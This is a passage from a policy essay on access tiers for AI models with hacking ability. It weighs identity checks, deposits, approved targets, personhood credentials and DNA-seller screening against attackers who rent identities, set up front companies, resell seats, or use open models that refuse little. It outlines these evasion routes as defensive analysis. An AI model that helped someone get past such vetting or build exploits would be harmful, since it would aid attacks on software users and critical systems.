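Anthropic's comparison deserves some caution because the company competes with Zhipu and has accused it of copying Claude, but the three estimates are fairly close. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if the gap stays at 6 to 7 months, an open-weight model will match it by about May or June 2027. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

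For some attacks, an open model is already good enough. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the code change before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to find the flaws and build attacks that let a malicious website read a visitor's files. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

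An attacker who can get this kind of exploit from an open model for $1,000 has no reason to pay more for gated access, so raising the cost of a tier from $1,000 to $86,700 adds no protection against it. Rented access at $500 would still be cheaper, but the attacker may prefer to pay the extra $500 for the open model and leave no record with a provider.

Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Open models seldom refuse requests, too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given.

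Over a period of years, gates probably can't keep powerful hacking abilities out of malicious hands, but a delay of half a year can make a large difference. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries that keeping these abilities from malicious users is no longer possible, and some people conclude that gates are pointless. In AISI's test, however, GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the network that its successors broke into every time, so an attacker whose open model only matched GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have failed there too.

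Defenders can also use the delay. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those discoveries protect people only if developers fix the flaws and users install the updates before attackers find the same flaws.

An attacker gains more from passing a gate if they can keep the account for years. A front company that takes a year to qualify gets the newest model at that point, and another six-month lead with each later release, unless the provider requires separate approval for each model.

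### Ways to raise the cost

**Requests refused in every tier.** A provider can refuse some requests from all users, as Anthropic does for extortion and mass destruction of data. For these requests, s falls towards zero, and an attacker gains nothing by spending years building trust. But a ban works only if the model can recognise the forbidden request. "Encrypt this hospital's files and write a ransom note" is easy to recognise, but a ban on dual-use work such as exploit development would also stop honest testers.

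**Approved targets.** Before a penetration test, a provider could ask the client to prove that it owns the systems by publishing a code on its website. The model's tools could then connect only to those systems. A front company could attack its own servers but not a bank's, so it would be much harder to use a vetted account for a live intrusion. The rule does less against exploits for common software, because an attacker can install the same program on his own server, get the model to build a working exploit there, and use it elsewhere without the model's help. It would also delay a defender who needs to examine an attacker's server during an emergency.

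A cap on seats can make reselling unprofitable. If a front that costs $26,000 has 75 seats and rents each out for $500, it makes $11,500 in profit. With eight seats, it takes in $4,000 and loses $22,000. The reseller would have to charge more than $3,250 per seat to make a profit, which is more than an open-weight exploit costs.

**Deposits.** Suppose that a user pays a deposit D when joining a tier, and the provider keeps it if it bans the user for abuse. Failed attempts then cost D as well, and the expected cost per successful misuse becomes

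(F + cT + (1 − s)D) / s

A $1,000 deposit raises the cost for rented identities from $500 to $4,500. An honest user loses about $50 in interest at 5% if the provider returns the deposit after a year, plus $10 on average if the provider wrongly keeps 1% of deposits. Unlike the threat of losing access, a deposit deters even an attacker who has no honest use for the tier.

Deposits, like entry fees, are hardest on poorer users. They also give the provider a financial reason to find users guilty. An independent body could hold the money and decide disputes, and a provider could waive the deposit for applicants supported by a university or a national incident response team.

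A contract could make an approved firm liable for damage its staff cause with the model. This gives an established company a strong reason to supervise its testers, but a front company with $500 in the bank has little to lose by signing. Requiring insurance would help, since the insurer would have its own money at stake and a reason to investigate the firm. However, the insurer might also refuse to cover new or unusual firms, even honest ones.

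**Delayed promotion.** The year's wait accounts for $20,000 of the $86,700 in the company example, and less if the firm earns money in the meantime. A provider could instead delay new members' access to each new model. Open models are about six months behind, so a six-month delay would deny newly admitted attackers and defenders alike almost all of the lead that makes the tier valuable. Because it also affects defenders, the delay is hard to justify except for the most dangerous models.

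Approved targets and deposits look like the most useful additions. They would be a small burden for most honest testing firms, but would make vetted accounts much less valuable for intrusions and more expensive to lose. Neither would do much to stop a patient attacker who wants one exploit for widely used software.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, require that an issuer give each eligible person at most one credential and that the holder appear under a different pseudonym at each service. Neither the issuer nor the services can link these pseudonyms, even if they work together. A government could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

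Like Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable certificate, such a credential would make a ban last without revealing the holder's name. AI providers would gain most from using these credentials for ordinary accounts. If renting one cost $100 and the safeguards stayed as strict, the cost of a successful misuse in the first row of the table would rise from $100 to $10,000. The credentials would add little to a vetted tier that already checks passports and limits each person to one account.

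The privacy that protects honest users would also remove some of the deterrent. A provider could not tell the police who had rented out a credential. It also could not warn other providers about a banned user, because the same person would have an unrelated pseudonym at each company. This seems acceptable for ordinary accounts, since most people have done nothing to justify an identity check, but a provider has good reason to want to know who is using a tier that unlocks working exploits.

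The system would also give the issuer a lot of power. Adler and colleagues warn that a dishonest issuer could create fraudulent credentials for its own use, and that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. A malicious website might also trick people into uploading their passports by claiming that their credentials needed renewing.

Renting is harder to prevent. *zk-X509* (2026), which proposes a private identity system based on existing digital certificates, acknowledges that no cryptographic mechanism can stop people from lending their credentials. Storing the secret key on a smart card that never releases it helps a little, because the lender must hand over the card or stay available. Legal liability may also deter lenders, but only if someone can identify them.

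*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes anonymous tokens that people would obtain with the European Union's planned digital identity wallets. The design deliberately lets people's own software use their tokens, so a website cannot tell a rented token from one that somebody's AI assistant is using with permission. The design instead limits how many visits each person's tokens allow, but current wallet specifications undermine that limit because they let a user delete a pseudonym and get a new one.

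Idena, a blockchain project, had participants take tests at the same moment to prove that they were separate people, which met Douceur's requirement for simultaneous testing. Organisers then rented accounts by paying participants for access to their keys, or simply controlled the participants. Porcelli cites research showing that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts.

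In other systems, existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such credentials, gives BrightID and Proof of Humanity as examples. These systems don't require passports, but they depend on how carefully members vouch for one another.

Cryptographers have proposed ways to make renting out a credential riskier. Under one scheme, a buyer could steal the seller's secret, so the seller would have to trust a stranger who may be a criminal. Another reveals the credential's owner after too many uses. Porcelli notes that neither is part of the existing standard for anonymous tokens. Even if they worked, someone desperate for money might accept the risk, and an attacker who needs only one exploit might finish before reaching the limit on uses.

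### How DNA sellers screen their customers

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem for longer. A vaccine researcher and a would-be bioterrorist might order the same piece of a virus. Since 2010, the US government has advised sellers to check both the sequence and the customer. The sequence check resembles an AI model's safeguards, and the customer check resembles vetting users for a tier.

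In 2024 Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported that it had sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies. Thirty-six companies shipped the DNA, so neither kind of check had stopped those orders. An attacker would still have needed considerable skill to make a working virus from the fragments.

An attacker needs only one careless seller, so stricter checks at one company achieve little while others ship the same product. AI providers have the same problem when their models are about equally capable, as Zhipu's switch from Fable to less protected models showed. If one provider has the strongest model, its checks matter more, at least until competitors catch up.

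DNA sellers have two advantages over AI providers. They ship a physical product to an address, which they can compare with the customer's stated work. A dangerous sequence is also dangerous no matter who orders it, so sellers can reserve their closest checks for a small number of orders. AI providers can do the same for requests involving attacks on critical infrastructure, but a similar filter would flag much of the ordinary work in a security tier.

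### Who should get access

OpenAI and Anthropic favour checking who users are. Their best argument is that, without these checks, a provider handling dual-use requests must either help attackers or refuse defenders. But s rises along with F, so a weak check on a powerful tier can leave the provider worse off than having no tier.

Uniform safeguards would remove this problem, because attackers would have no looser tier to reach. They would also spare users the passport checks. But defenders would face the refusals that many complained about in 2026, and some would move to open-weight models that refuse almost nothing. Uniform safeguards make most sense for requests that very few defenders need to make.

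Another option is to release the most capable models to far fewer users. The best example is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, and the 10,000 vulnerabilities its users found suggest that a small group can do a lot of good. Nobody knows how many more a larger group would have found. A short list is also less secure than it looks, since people in a Discord chat used Mythos Preview through a contractor. And it leaves out people who maintain important software without a large employer. Lasse Collin of XZ Utils, for example, would probably not have been on a list of 40 organisations.

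The objection that gates mainly exclude independent researchers and people in poorer countries is strong. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Most of these people do not want to test networks, but a skilled researcher may live in a country whose documents a provider does not accept. Porcelli's scheme would exclude everyone outside the European Union. Independent researchers also cannot apply for the upper tiers as individuals.

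These rules can be harder for an honest outsider to meet than for a criminal. A criminal in a country without accepted documents can rent a passport from somebody elsewhere for $100, but an honest researcher there won't do that and so stays excluded. Even where documents are not a problem, certificates and company registration cost $2,000, which is a minor expense for a London testing firm but several months' income for many independent researchers.

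Exclusion also weakens security. Local researchers are often best placed to find flaws in the software that their country's hospitals and banks use, and attackers anywhere can exploit those flaws. Open-weight models reduce the harm because they are strong tools that excluded researchers can use without showing a passport. But they are about six months behind the best models, which a criminal with a rented identity may be able to use.

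A provider could admit more of these people without making entry easier for attackers. A national incident response team or an established university could vouch for a few independent researchers each year, and lose that right if it vouched carelessly. A researcher could also qualify by reporting a serious flaw in widely used software, which takes skill and time rather than money. Staff would need time to review both kinds of application, but providers could start with a few hundred places and publish how many applicants they accept and reject from each country.
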